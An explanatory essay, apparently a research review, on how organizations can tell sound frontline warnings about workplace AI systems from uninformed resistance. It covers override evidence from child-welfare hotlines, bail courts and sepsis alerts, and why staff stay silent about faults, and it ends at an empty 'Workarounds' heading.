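# How organizations can tell valid safety warnings from uninformed resistance when frontline staff object to AI

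## What frontline objections to AI contain

Hospitals, banks, call centres and shops now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to flag sick patients, approve loans, assign shifts and recommend what employees should do next. Staff who work with these systems often object to them. Some have noticed a real failure, occasionally before anyone else. Others have misunderstood the system or have a private reason to want it gone, and quite a few have both a sound observation and a private reason. Whoever receives the objection has to work out which of these applies, usually with little time and after the organization has paid for the system.

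### Terms

A hypothetical hospital buys a program that alerts nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital is the deployer, the organization that uses the AI system, and the software company that built it is the developer. The European Union's AI Act makes much the same distinction but calls the developer a "provider". A company can be the deployer of one system and the provider of another, according to the compliance guide Agent Liability EU. The nurses are frontline staff, people who use an AI system's outputs, or deal with their effects, in their daily work. The term also covers testers inside AI companies.

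Resistance is any refusal, avoidance, delay or criticism of an AI system by its intended users, whatever their reason. A nurse who dismisses an alert without reading it is resisting. An objection is resistance put into words. An objection, or part of one, is a warning if it makes a checkable claim that the system fails or could cause harm. "I hate this thing" is only an objection, whereas "It gave no alert on Tuesday night for two patients who had sepsis" is also a warning, even if the records later show that the nurse was wrong.

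Voice is voluntarily telling someone with the power to act about a problem, concern or idea at work. Morrison (2014), in *Employee Voice and Silence*, contrasts it with silence, which is withholding a concern one has. A nurse who sees a problem on the ward and tells the manager is using voice, while one who sees it and says nothing is silent. A nurse who was off duty and saw nothing is doing neither. Morrison (2022), in a second review under the same title, excludes from voice both talk among peers, such as grumbling to a colleague, and whistleblowing to outsiders, such as a newspaper.

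Whether people speak up depends partly on psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can ask questions, admit errors and disagree without being punished or humiliated. Edmondson (2023) describes it as "felt permission for candor" in *Work Without Fear*, a talk on patient safety. On a ward that has it, a junior nurse can tell a senior doctor, "I don't understand this score." Psychological safety is distinct from AI literacy, which is knowledge of how AI systems work, what they can do and where they fail. A nurse with some AI literacy knows that a program tuned to catch nearly every case of sepsis will also raise false alarms.

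### Four kinds of complaint

A manager usually notices the behaviour first, such as an ignored alert or a sour remark, and has to find out the reason for it. *A multilevel model of resistance to information technology implementation* (Lapointe and Rivard, 2005) compared earlier accounts of resistance to IT and identified five components: the behaviour, the people who resist, the object they resist, the threats involved and the conditions that existed beforehand. For AI at work, it helps to sort the object and the threat into four kinds. A person may object that the system gives wrong outputs, that it does not fit the work, that it harms their own job, pay or autonomy, or that using it is wrong in principle.

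*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) includes real cases of the first three, drawn from interviews with 16 people in healthcare, finance and management in the United States. Each had used a workplace AI system for at least three months. Two bank branch managers complained of outputs they believed were wrong. They said the automated loan system missed the circumstances behind some bankruptcies, such as a natural disaster or a medical-insurance problem, and gave them little way to add those facts. The managers may well have been right, though the interviews cannot show whether those customers would have repaid.

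An accurate system can still be of little use to staff if it doesn't fit their needs. A radiologist told Lee and colleagues that the software gave experts and trainees the same display, although experts want a quick signal and trainees need the reasoning. A loan officer got answers such as "no" or "refer with caution" and had nothing to tell a customer who asked what to do next.

Staff complained of harm to themselves mostly where software assigned their work. One crew member at a chain wanted to know why the same colleague was always at the bar, and missed the contact with managers that the scheduling system had replaced. Such complaints are often self-interested, which tempts managers to dismiss them, but they can also be true. Three months of rotas would show whether the same colleague was always at the bar. A person's stake in the outcome also doesn't determine whether their other claims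 about the system are accurate.

Testing cannot refute an objection based on principle. A call handler, for example, may believe that a human being should answer a suicidal caller, however well the software performs. The organization has to argue the point or change its policy.

In practice, people mix these kinds of objection together. Suppose a nurse in the invented hospital says, "That sepsis alarm keeps going off for people who are fine, always in the middle of the drug round, and then I have to justify myself to a computer for trusting my own eyes, which is no way to look after anyone." Her remark about false alarms is a claim about outputs, which the hospital can check by comparing alarms with diagnoses. Her remark about the drug round is a claim about fit, which it can check against the times in the system's log. Her objection to justifying herself is a complaint about autonomy, and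 the last clause is a view about what nursing should be.

Any of the four claims can be right while the others are wrong. The alarm might go off only as often as the developer promised, and the interruptions might still cause nurses to make drug errors. A manager who hears only the last claim will label the nurse hostile to technology and never count the alarms, while one who hears only the first may have the alarm retuned and not understand why she is just as unhappy as before.

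The parts of an objection can also affect one another. If a nurse must justify in writing every decision that departs from the system's recommendation, it becomes easier to accept a wrong alert than to override it. A recruiting director described a similar pressure to Lee and colleagues, saying that once the AI has made its recommendation, choosing otherwise "feels like the decision that needs defending". In such cases, a complaint about autonomy may be a sign of errors that nobody is correcting.

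### Two ways to get it wrong

An organization can dismiss a true warning, or it can stop a useful system because of a false one. Different people pay for each.

When a manager dismisses a true warning, the system goes on failing. The failures first harm patients, customers or passengers, but they also affect the staff who stand between those people and the system. A banker whose software approved or denied loans told Lee and colleagues that "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". The researchers call this an asymmetry of accountability and authority, because the worker answers for an outcome that the system decided. The person who chose the system or dismissed the complaint may not feel the effects for a long time.

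Stopping a useful system hurts people who mostly never find out. If the sepsis alarm was catching cases early and the hospital turns it off, the patients it would have caught are unlikely to know that it could have helped them. Colleagues can also be harmed. A supply chain analyst in the same interviews was exasperated with people who ignored the scheduling system, because "it breaks everything for everyone else". *Revisiting resistance to change and how to manage it* (Warrick, 2023) lists delay, wasted money, lower productivity and lost confidence in leaders among the harms that resistance in general can do to an organization.

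Sixteen interviews can show who is affected but not how badly, and the severity surely varies a great deal. A missed case of sepsis can kill someone, while a bad rota disrupts a week's work. There is also a trade-off between ignoring true warnings and losing good tools. A hospital that suspends a sepsis alarm at the first complaint will seldom ignore a true warning but will often lose a good tool, and one that demands proof before acting will have the opposite problem. To reduce both errors, a hospital has to find out more quickly and with fewer resources whether a complaint is true.

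### From obstacle to information

For much of the last century, management writers described staff who objected to something new as resisting change, and saw it as the manager's job to overcome that resistance. *Challenging "Resistance to Change"* (Dent and Goldberg, 1999) traces the term to the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who meant a force in a whole system that acted on managers and employees alike. Later writers dropped that context and increasingly explained resistance by individual psychology.

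The first major study of resistance to change took place in the 1940s at a pajama factory with more than 500 production workers. As Warrick recounts, Lester Coch and John French introduced changes to different groups in different ways and concluded that participation did most to reduce resistance. But they measured whether workers met management's production rates, so someone who kept pace but thought the new method was foolish would have counted as a success. A hospital makes the same mistake if it assumes that staff approve of an alarm because they use it heavily.

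A few people said early on that resistance might carry information. In 1969 Paul Lawrence, quoted by Warrick, called it "an important signal calling for further inquiry by management", whether or not the resistance was soundly based. The idea took a long time to become central to the research.

Piderit (2000), in *Rethinking Resistance and Recognizing Ambivalence*, argued that managers can use the label "resistance" to dismiss valid concerns, and that they have a motive to do so because people readily blame others when a project fails. Employees blame managers in the same way. People who oppose a plan may be acting on ethical principle or trying to protect the organization. They also risk their own prospects, which in Piderit's view makes frivolous opposition unlikely. This last argument applies better to open dissent than to quiet avoidance, since a nurse who ignores an alert may face no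 consequences.

Piderit's main proposal was to stop placing people on a single scale from support to opposition. What a person believes about a change, feels about it and intends to do about it can conflict, which Piderit called ambivalence. One middle manager believed that a restructuring around a company-wide software system was badly needed, and was enthusiastic at first. Later he planned to press his leaders to cancel it unless they gave the project proper support. Of Piderit's twelve interviewees, seven professionals and five managers, nine reported ambivalence, either at first or throughout. The interviews were meant as illustration, and twelve people are too few to show how common ambivalence is. But they do show how a manager who asks staff only whether they support a change can miss their mixed responses to it.

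Ford, Ford and D'Amelio (2008) argued in *Resistance to change* that the usual account is one-sided because it treats resistance as an irrational reaction by staff and leaves out what managers did, or failed to do, to cause it. They also proposed that resistance can be a resource for change.

*Decoding Resistance to Change* (Ford and Ford, 2009), a magazine article, describes the head of a vehicle service organization who wanted to install satellite positioning and computer communications. His supervisors had each told him they wanted the new equipment, but as a group they objected to it. His predecessor had promised four men promotions and raises for learning an earlier system in eight weeks, and never kept the promise. The supervisors were objecting to that broken promise, which testing the new equipment would not have revealed.

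Ford and Ford seem to miss a problem in another of their cases. A hospital IT executive faced angry staff when launching new registration and reimbursement systems, and the insurance team feared losing access to historical files. The executive postponed the rollout, held meetings to explain the changes, and concluded that the whole staff needed educating about the systems' purpose. The insurance team's fear was a warning that someone could have checked in an afternoon, but Ford and Ford never report whether the files became inaccessible.

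Their evidence comes from their own research and consulting, and most of the cases they describe end well. They concede that some people resisted only because a change didn't suit them.

Critics object that managers still have the power to decide which resistance is useful. A third story from Ford and Ford supports them. While merging a 110-person phone centre with 30 billing specialists, its leader collected everyone's worries and ideas. Staff won the right to train one another, but they did not pursue suggestions to drop the cross-training or the move because they knew that neither was really negotiable. Thomas and Hardy (2011), in *Reframing resistance to organizational change*, argue that writers who celebrate resistance neglect power just as much as those who demonize it. Reed and McDermott (2020), in *Reframing and reacting to employees' responses to change*, describe the resulting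 "double bind" in healthcare, where leaders encourage staff to challenge a plan but may still punish a challenge they consider inappropriate.

Ybema, Thomas and Hardy (2016), in *Organizational Change and Resistance*, add that managers may lack the expertise to judge whether an objection would improve the plan. They also criticize scholars who routinely side with workers and end up portraying resisters as always right.

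The critics' point matters for AI because a manager who welcomes only objections that improve a rollout will hear about clumsy screens and badly timed alarms but dismiss the nurse who says the hospital should not use the system at all. That nurse is sometimes right, and a warning can be valid even if it does not help the project go ahead.

To handle objections well, an organization first needs staff to report what they have seen, but fear or past experience keeps many from doing so. Someone then has to split each objection into separate claims and rank them, so that a possible danger to patients does not wait behind a complaint about a button's colour. The organization has to test the claims that can be tested, then respond to what the person actually said. A training course is a poor response to a report of missed patients. Offering one by reflex rests on the deficit model, the assumption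 that people object to a technology because they lack knowledge of it. The organization also has to check that its reporting channels carry objections to someone able to investigate them, because a lack of reports can mean either that the system works or that staff have given up reporting.

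## When frontline judgement about AI is right and when it is wrong

A nurse who dismisses a sepsis alert is predicting that the patient is fine. If nurses are usually right when they disagree with the program, the hospital should suspect a fault whenever they complain, but if they are usually wrong, even many complaints may show only that the program is unpopular. Researchers have mostly studied this question through such overrides, because organizations record them and can often find out what happened next. An employer learns less from an override than from a detailed objection, since an override comes without a reason, but a large number of overrides can show how good people's judgement is when they disagree with a system.

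People and AI systems make different kinds of errors. In *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in judges' decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write the system's prediction as f(X), where X is the recorded facts, such as age and criminal history. A person's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is relevant information that nobody recorded, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε is noise, such as fatigue or a defendant's manner in court. The functions f and g also differ, because software combines the same facts in the same way every time and people don't. An override therefore improves on the system's prediction only if what the person learns from U outweighs the errors from noise and inconsistency.

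### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

The best evidence in favour of frontline judgement comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault gave hotline workers wrong risk scores for more than two years. When someone phones to report possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send the case for investigation (screen it in) or screen it out. In August 2016 the county gave these workers the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool used records of the family's past contact with child welfare, the courts and other services to predict whether each child would later enter care outside the home and whether someone would phone about the child again.

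The tool turned each prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest score for any child in the case. If any child's score for care outside the home reached 18, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", but a worker could still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

The fault was that some of the tool's database queries returned zero when the true value was higher, so the calculation could omit part of a family's history. The displayed scores were usually close to the correct ones, and when they were wrong they were mostly too low. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the workers did not know about the fault, which lasted until February 2019. But they could open the underlying records, where the history was intact.

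*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with those the same model later produced from corrected data, in 11,802 cases where workers had a real choice. Among cases that displayed a score from 11 to 15, workers screened in for investigation almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest, so they were using more than the displayed score. Their choices also seem to have been sound, because social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, against 15% of the others in that range.

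Workers did less well with scores that were too high. They screened out 43% of the cases that carried the mandatory label by mistake, compared with 34% of all cases that carried it, even though each of these decisions needed a supervisor's approval. This is some evidence that they could recognize wrong labels, but they still followed most of them.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a second paper by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, used the same data in 2022 to compare cases with the same recalculated score, adjusting for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. When the displayed score was too low, the odds that a worker would screen the case in were about 1.7 times as high as when it was correct. The odds that an investigation would lead to services, or reopen an old case, were about 2.8 times as high.

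If the workers had only been making up for the fault, they would have treated the two groups alike. The fault probably did not occur at random, and the families it affected were probably in more danger than even the corrected scores implied. The workers noticed this danger, possibly without realizing that the score was wrong.

The reanalysis found some signs that workers relied too much on mandatory labels that were wrong. They screened in these cases more often than similar cases without the label, and the investigations led to services less often. Fogliato and colleagues read this as a slight tendency to automation bias, which means following a system's recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. The evidence is weak, because there were only 41 such cases and neither difference met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. It is consistent with the earlier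 figures, since 57% can be lower than the rate for correct labels and still be too high.

Overrides also narrowed the racial gap in screening decisions. If the county had relied on the tool alone while investigating the same share of cases, it would have screened in 66% of cases involving Black children and 51% of other cases. Workers advised by the tool screened in 62% and 53%, respectively.

Experience made only a small difference to how workers responded to the score. Cheng and Chouldechova compared 11 senior workers, who had each screened at least 300 cases both before and after the tool arrived, with 16 junior workers who started later and 49 temporary staff. The seniors followed the score slightly less closely. Each extra point raised their chance of screening a case in by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for the juniors. But when the displayed score was too low, all three groups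 compensated by about the same amount, roughly 14 percentage points in cases without the mandatory label.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the Allegheny evidence. Most of the errors were small, and only about 10% of cases were off by more than five points. The recalculated score is also only a better-informed prediction by the same model, so a worker who disagreed with it was not necessarily wrong. Whether a family received services is a better check, but it depends on another employee's judgement and is unknown for the cases that workers screened out.

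Good judgement by staff can also keep a faulty system running, by preventing the worst consequences of its errors. For more than two years, workers corrected many individual scores without anyone on the hotline learning that the tool was broken. Their overrides formed a pattern that might have exposed the fault if someone had reviewed those cases together.

### Caseworkers who explained the score away

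The Allegheny researchers had records of what workers decided but not why. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado, which had just introduced a different tool with a similar 20-point scale. Teams there discussed each report of maltreatment and reached a provisional decision. Some teams, chosen at random, then looked at the risk score before finalizing it. The transcripts cover 207 reports, each discussed for about 12 minutes.

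The score changed two decisions, both in cases where the team had meant to screen the report out before seeing a high score (a 16 and a 20). Otherwise, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions. Caseworkers never questioned a score that matched their own view. They gave little weight to scores in the middle of the scale, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". When a score contradicted them, they looked for errors in the score rather than in their decision.

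Some of their explanations were correct. Caseworkers pointed out that the tool, which used only past records, could not take account of the current report. In one case a child had been hurt in a fight with the mother, and a caseworker said that without the family's earlier history the score "would be a 1". Other explanations were mistaken. Several people assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, but the tool did not use criminal records. Some admitted they had not read the training materials. A manager in the room would have heard the same team express a sound warning about missing information and a false belief about the data, and could not have told them apart by tone of voice.

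The researchers had no data on what later happened to the children, so nobody can say how often the teams were right. Their uneven scrutiny is a problem either way, because a team that examines only the scores it disagrees with will find flaws, some of them real, but will miss cases where it and the tool made the same mistake.

The score mattered little in Douglas County, though it had shifted decisions in Allegheny. After Allegheny introduced its tool, the share of the highest-risk cases that workers screened in rose from 65% to 77%. Workers there saw the score before they decided, and needed approval to override the highest scores. In Douglas County, the teams had already committed themselves to a decision before they saw the score, and the tool was new. The larger trial that the transcripts came from did find that caseworkers were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk reports when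 they could see the score. The number of overrides in a workplace may depend on such arrangements as much as on how good the system is.

### Evidence that overrides often do harm

Psychologists were comparing experts with simple formulas long before hospitals could buy AI. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald, Lebow and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. Statistical methods were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts clearly outperformed them in only a small minority of studies. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas than less experienced ones.

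Defenders of expert judgement have a good reply, which goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in the 1950s. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but you know that he broke his leg this morning, you would be right to ignore the formula. Staff who object to an AI system often believe they know a similarly decisive fact that the system has missed. Sometimes they do, but people think they have found such exceptions more often than they really have.

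In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Software rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire against the rating. The trade publication Carrier Management (2015), reporting on an early version of the research, said greens stayed in the job 12 days longer than yellows, who stayed 17 days longer than reds. These are sizeable differences, since the median stay was about three months. The early version, also titled *Discretion in Hiring*, estimated that testing increased time in the job by about 15%. Managers who overruled the test more often, with similar applicants to choose from, made worse hires on average. If they had known something useful that the test missed, their hires should have stayed longer. Time in the job is a narrow measure, though, and a manager may reasonably prefer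 a pleasant colleague who leaves sooner.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) examined bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release defendants before trial. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of those judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

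Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of how a defendant will behave. Both groups had information that the algorithm lacked, but only the better judges used it well. The sample had only 62 judges, about six of them in the better group, so this account of what they did right is tentative.

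Earlier bail research suggests that inconsistency is one cause. In a 2018 study described in the same review, Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. A model trained only to imitate the judges made better decisions than they did, presumably because it left out their day-to-day variation. Overrides can also introduce prejudice. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia judges' departures from a sentencing tool's advice were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants, the reverse of what the hotline workers in Allegheny achieved.

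Yet a system being statistical is not enough reason to defer to it. In the first randomized field trial of a risk score in court, covering 1,891 cases, judges followed the score's recommendation about 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who had no score. A separate analysis of the trial found that the tool on its own misclassified more people than the judges did and was needlessly harsh in recommending cash bail. Most tools in this literature are simple statistical models rather than the AI systems that employers now buy. The better the system, the less room there is for staff to improve on it by overriding it.

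### Why people trust too little or too much

People can misjudge a system even when they have seen it perform. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran experiments in which participants chose between relying on a statistical model and a human forecaster. One task was to predict how well students would do in a business degree. Participants who had seen the model make mistakes as it forecast were less willing to use it than those who had not seen its forecasts, even if they had also seen it beat the human. The researchers called this reluctance algorithm aversion. Participants appear to have forgiven the person's errors more easily than the model's. The same researchers later found that people were more willing to use a model if they could adjust its forecasts a little.

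A complaint can be accurate about an incident and wrong about what to do next. A nurse may correctly report that an AI alarm missed a patient and conclude that the ward would be safer without it. But whether the ward would be safer depends on how many patients the nurses would miss without the alarm, which she can't know from one incident.

De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found algorithm aversion in forecasting, where any person or model will sometimes be wrong, and automation bias in tasks such as flying a plane or diagnosing a patient, where there is a fact to discover. Pilots in highly automated cockpits, for instance, may rely on an automatic warning instead of looking for trouble themselves. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the system raised no flag, and errors of commission, when a person acts on a flag that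 is wrong. Time pressure and complicated tasks seem to make people rely on systems more.

Staff may also agree with an AI to protect themselves. The economist Albright studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. The results fit the idea that a mistake is less damaging to a judge who can point to a recommendation afterwards. The recruiting director who felt a need to defend any departure from the AI faced much the same incentive. Few overrides are therefore weak evidence that staff think the system is right.

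### Two sepsis alerts

Dismissing an alert may save clinicians time or lead to a patient's death, depending on the alert. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles, Donnelly and colleagues (2021) tested a model made by Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical record software, on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. About 7% of the stays involved sepsis. At the threshold they tested, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis.

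Wong and colleagues measured the model's scores, not clinicians' reactions to them, but on their figures a clinician who dismissed every alert without reading it would have been right about 88% of the time. Reading the alerts would have helped little, because the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had failed to treat promptly, 7% of all patients with sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra, Heiler and colleagues, 2024) counted only the predictions that the model made before clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis and order tests. On those, the model did about as well as chance. Much of its apparent skill had come from signs in the records that doctors already suspected sepsis.

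The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is the opposite case. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry, Sridharan and colleagues, 2022) covers five hospitals where the system monitored 590,736 patients. The main analysis included 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. A clinician confirmed the alert within three hours for 4,220 of them, but not for the other 2,657. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alerts were confirmed within three hours, a relative reduction of about 19%.

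If the alert caused that difference, some patients died because clinicians ignored it. But the study was not randomized. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts sooner for patients whose sepsis was easier to recognize and treat, or on better-run wards. The senior author also founded the company that sells the system. The analysis left out patients who turned out not to have sepsis, whose alerts clinicians were right to dismiss.

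| | Epic Sepsis Model | TREWS |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers measured | Accuracy of scores in 38,455 hospital stays | Outcomes for 6,877 flagged patients with sepsis |
| Main result | Missed 67% of sepsis cases; 12% of flagged stays involved sepsis | Deaths 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours |
| What a dismissed alert probably meant | Usually a false alarm | For a patient with sepsis, possibly a costly delay |

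Suppose the hypothetical hospital finds that its nurses dismiss four out of ten alerts. It can't tell from that figure alone whether the alarm is bad or whether it is good but people have stopped reading it. The developer's own test results can't settle the question either. Epic, for example, had reported considerably better accuracy than Wong and colleagues found.

### Reading workplace accidents backwards

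Another way to assess frontline judgement is to start with known failures and ask whether workers had wanted something different. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) does this with a public database of AI incidents, drawn mostly from news stories. The abstract mentions 1,524 reports, but the main results are based on 214 incidents.

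The researchers surveyed 202 workers about the traits they would want in an AI system for tasks they knew well, such as whether it should be practical or imaginative. They then used GPT-5, a large language model, to assess from the news reports whether the system had shown the opposite of the trait workers preferred for each task in an incident, and whether the incident would still have happened without that mismatch. By this test, mismatches caused 179 of the 214 incidents, or 84%. The most common kind, in 59% of the affected tasks, was a system that gave fast and basic answers when workers wanted precise ones.

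This is weaker support for listening to staff than it first appears. Nearly any system that fails at a task was less precise than someone wanted, so the most common mismatch tells us little more than that an incident occurred. The language model's verdicts agreed closely with those of two researchers (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), which reduces the concern about using a model as judge. However, the researchers reviewed the model's answers instead of working out their own first, which makes agreement more likely. The model and the researchers also both depended on what journalists had chosen to report.

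The larger gap is that De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues looked only at failures. Many systems may lack the traits workers want without causing an incident, so these data can't show how often a complaint about missing traits predicts one. The surveyed workers also weren't the people involved in the incidents. Similarly, the paper's claim that developers could be responsible for 74% of the mismatched tasks rests on a survey of 197 developers' preferences, not on evidence about how the systems were built.

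Individual cases in the collection are more persuasive than the percentages. In one, a South African legal team used a research tool that produced nonexistent court cases. In another, engineers could not switch off an automated system that kept making wrong decisions about sending out field staff, in situations that "only a human operator could understand". A complaint from either workplace would have been specific and easy to check.

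### Conditions that favour staff

An objection deserves more weight when the person had information that the system lacked. The hotline workers, for example, could hear the caller and open the family's file. In research on shops, store managers who changed an automated stock order sometimes improved it by allowing for in-store handling costs, which the software left out. Organizations can ask what the person saw and whether the system had access to it. Extra information doesn't always improve judgement, because the weaker bail judges also had it and it made their decisions worse.

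Quick feedback matters because people cannot learn from errors they never hear about. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi compare experiments in which members of the public predicted whether defendants would reoffend. In one study, where people learned after each prediction whether they had been right, they did about as well as a commercial risk tool. In studies without immediate feedback, they did considerably worse. A call handler who reads out a wrong address finds out within seconds, but judges get little immediate feedback. Neither do the bank managers who objected to the automated loan system, since a customer who is refused a loan has no chance to repay it.

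Frontline staff can also see some errors more easily than others. A lawyer can look up an invented court case, and a hotline worker can notice a low risk score on a case with a thick file. A score that is somewhat too high looks like any other high score, which may be why workers in Allegheny corrected such scores less reliably. For the same reason, a nurse's report of one absurd alert is more reliable than a claim that the alarm goes off "too often", which someone has to check by counting the alerts.

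Relevant experience is harder to identify, and seniority is a poor measure of it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that the hotline workers did well partly because many had learned to screen cases before the tool existed, and they wondered whether later recruits would do as well. Later recruits did, at least in compensating for scores that were too low. Both groups could still consult the original records, which may have mattered more than their years in the job.

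## Why staff stay silent about AI failures

Staff sometimes don't report an AI system's faults because they don't know about them. The hotline workers in Allegheny County made up for wrong risk scores without learning that the tool was faulty. Many other faults are obvious to the people who use a system every day, but some of those people still say nothing. Psychological safety affects some of their reasons for staying silent much more than others.

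### Fear of punishment

An employee who reports a failure may expect a poor appraisal, worse shifts or a reputation for being difficult. If the failure involves an AI system, a manager may also mistake the employee's criticism for a refusal to use it. WRITER (2026), a company that sells AI software to businesses, surveyed 1,200 senior executives. It found that 60% planned to lay off employees who can't or won't use AI, and 77% warned that people who refuse to become proficient in it would miss out on promotion.

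WRITER also reports that 29% of the employees admitted to "sabotaging" their company's AI strategy, but its examples of sabotage include refusing to use AI. An accountant who stops using a tool because it invents figures could count as a saboteur. If her managers saw it that way, she would have good reason not to tell them why she stopped, and the company would miss her warning about the tool.

Reporting a fault also seems more stressful than offering an idea. In the 2022 review, Morrison describes evidence that raising a problem makes people more anxious, whereas making a suggestion makes them proud. A nurse can propose a clearer screen for the sepsis alarm without offending anyone. But if she reports that the alarm missed a patient, she implies that someone bought a bad system and invites the question of why she didn't catch the sepsis sooner herself.

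People also keep quiet for reasons other than fear. Morrison cites a study of 33 countries that separated fear from two other motives for silence, resignation and the wish to protect others. Where people more readily accepted unequal power, employees were more often silent out of resignation or to protect someone, but not more often out of fear. A nurse might say nothing about an AI alarm that fails because a colleague she likes spent a year getting it installed.

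### Doubt that anything will change

Some employees stay silent because they are resigned to reports achieving nothing. Suppose a call handler at an ambulance service notices that the software transcribing her calls confuses two streets with similar names. She reports it, gets an automatic thank-you and sees the same mistake a month later. She isn't afraid to report it again, but she doesn't think it's worth the five minutes it would take.

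Staff have some good reasons for this attitude when the problem is with an AI system. The manager who hears the complaint usually can't change the software and has to persuade the developer to do it. The failure may also be hard to reproduce. A chatbot that invents a refund policy in the morning may state the correct one when the IT department tests it in the afternoon, which makes the employee who reported the error look careless.

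Lower-status staff have more reason to doubt that their reports will count. Morrison notes that supervisors gave higher-status employees more credit for speaking up, even when lower-status employees spoke up more often. If a healthcare assistant and a senior doctor both notice a patient the alarm missed, the assistant may reasonably expect her report to have less effect, though she probably spent more time at the bedside.

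### Unwritten rules

Employees also follow unstated rules about speaking up. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) reports four studies of these rules, beginning with interviews at a large corporation. It calls the rules implicit voice theories, meaning beliefs, which people rarely question, about the situations in which it is unsafe or improper to speak up. Employees who held such beliefs were reluctant to voice even suggestions that would have helped the company. The paper identifies five of these beliefs, each of which could easily stop someone from reporting an AI failure.

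| Unwritten rule | How it might work with an AI system |
|---|---|
| The boss will take criticism personally | A ward manager chose the sepsis alarm, so nurses treat its errors as a delicate subject |
| You need solid data or a solution before you speak | A driver's route planner sent him towards a low bridge once, and he thinks once is not enough |
| Don't go over your boss's head | A supervisor shrugs off a fault, and the call handler doesn't contact the team that runs the software |
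| Don't embarrass the boss in public | A shop worker says nothing while her manager shows off the scheduling system to head office |
| Speaking up harms your career | A loan officer hoping for promotion avoids criticizing a system that the bank has just advertised |

People who follow these rules may not feel afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, an article about the research, quotes Detert and Edmondson as saying that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place". According to a summary of *Implicit Voice Theories*, people learn the rules early in life and apply them without deliberating, which helps explain why they hold back even where speaking up is safe. Staff may therefore take a long time to voice criticism to a new ward manager, even one who sincerely welcomes it.

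With AI, the rule about data probably does the most harm. A nurse on one ward can't calculate how often an alarm misses sepsis, let alone fix the alarm. She can describe exactly what happened to one patient, but under the rule, one patient isn't enough to justify a report. An organization that asks every complainant for proof of a pattern will reinforce the rule, even though the organization, not the nurse, holds the records that could reveal one.

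### Open secrets

Some faults go unreported because everybody knows about them. *The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019) found that employees were less willing to raise a problem if they thought their colleagues also knew about it. Each person felt less responsible for taking on the burden of speaking up, since someone else could do it just as well.

Maryland Smith's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019), a summary from the University of Maryland's business school, describes the three studies behind this finding. The first surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company. The others were experiments, one with 163 undergraduates and one with 440 working adults, who responded to a scenario instead of a real problem at work. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for whether people felt safe speaking up and whether they thought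 it would make a difference. A hospital could therefore address both concerns and still have this problem.

Software makes open secrets more likely because a faulty program can repeat the same mistake for every user on every shift, while a careless colleague's mistakes vary from day to day. Hussain and colleagues also argue that staff are more likely to stay silent about a shared problem when they have good relationships with their managers, because each can easily assume that someone else has already mentioned it. If so, a popular ward manager may hear less from each nurse about a fault that all the nurses have seen.

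Even if each person is less willing to report a fault when others know of it, the manager may be more likely to hear about it. Suppose a nurse who alone knows of a fault has a 50% chance of reporting it. If ten nurses know and each independently has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If each has only a 5% chance, it falls to about 40%. The three studies concerned individual willingness, so they can't show which case is more typical. In both cases ten nurses know of the fault, so a manager who receives one report would be wrong to conclude that only one nurse has seen it.

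### Workarounds

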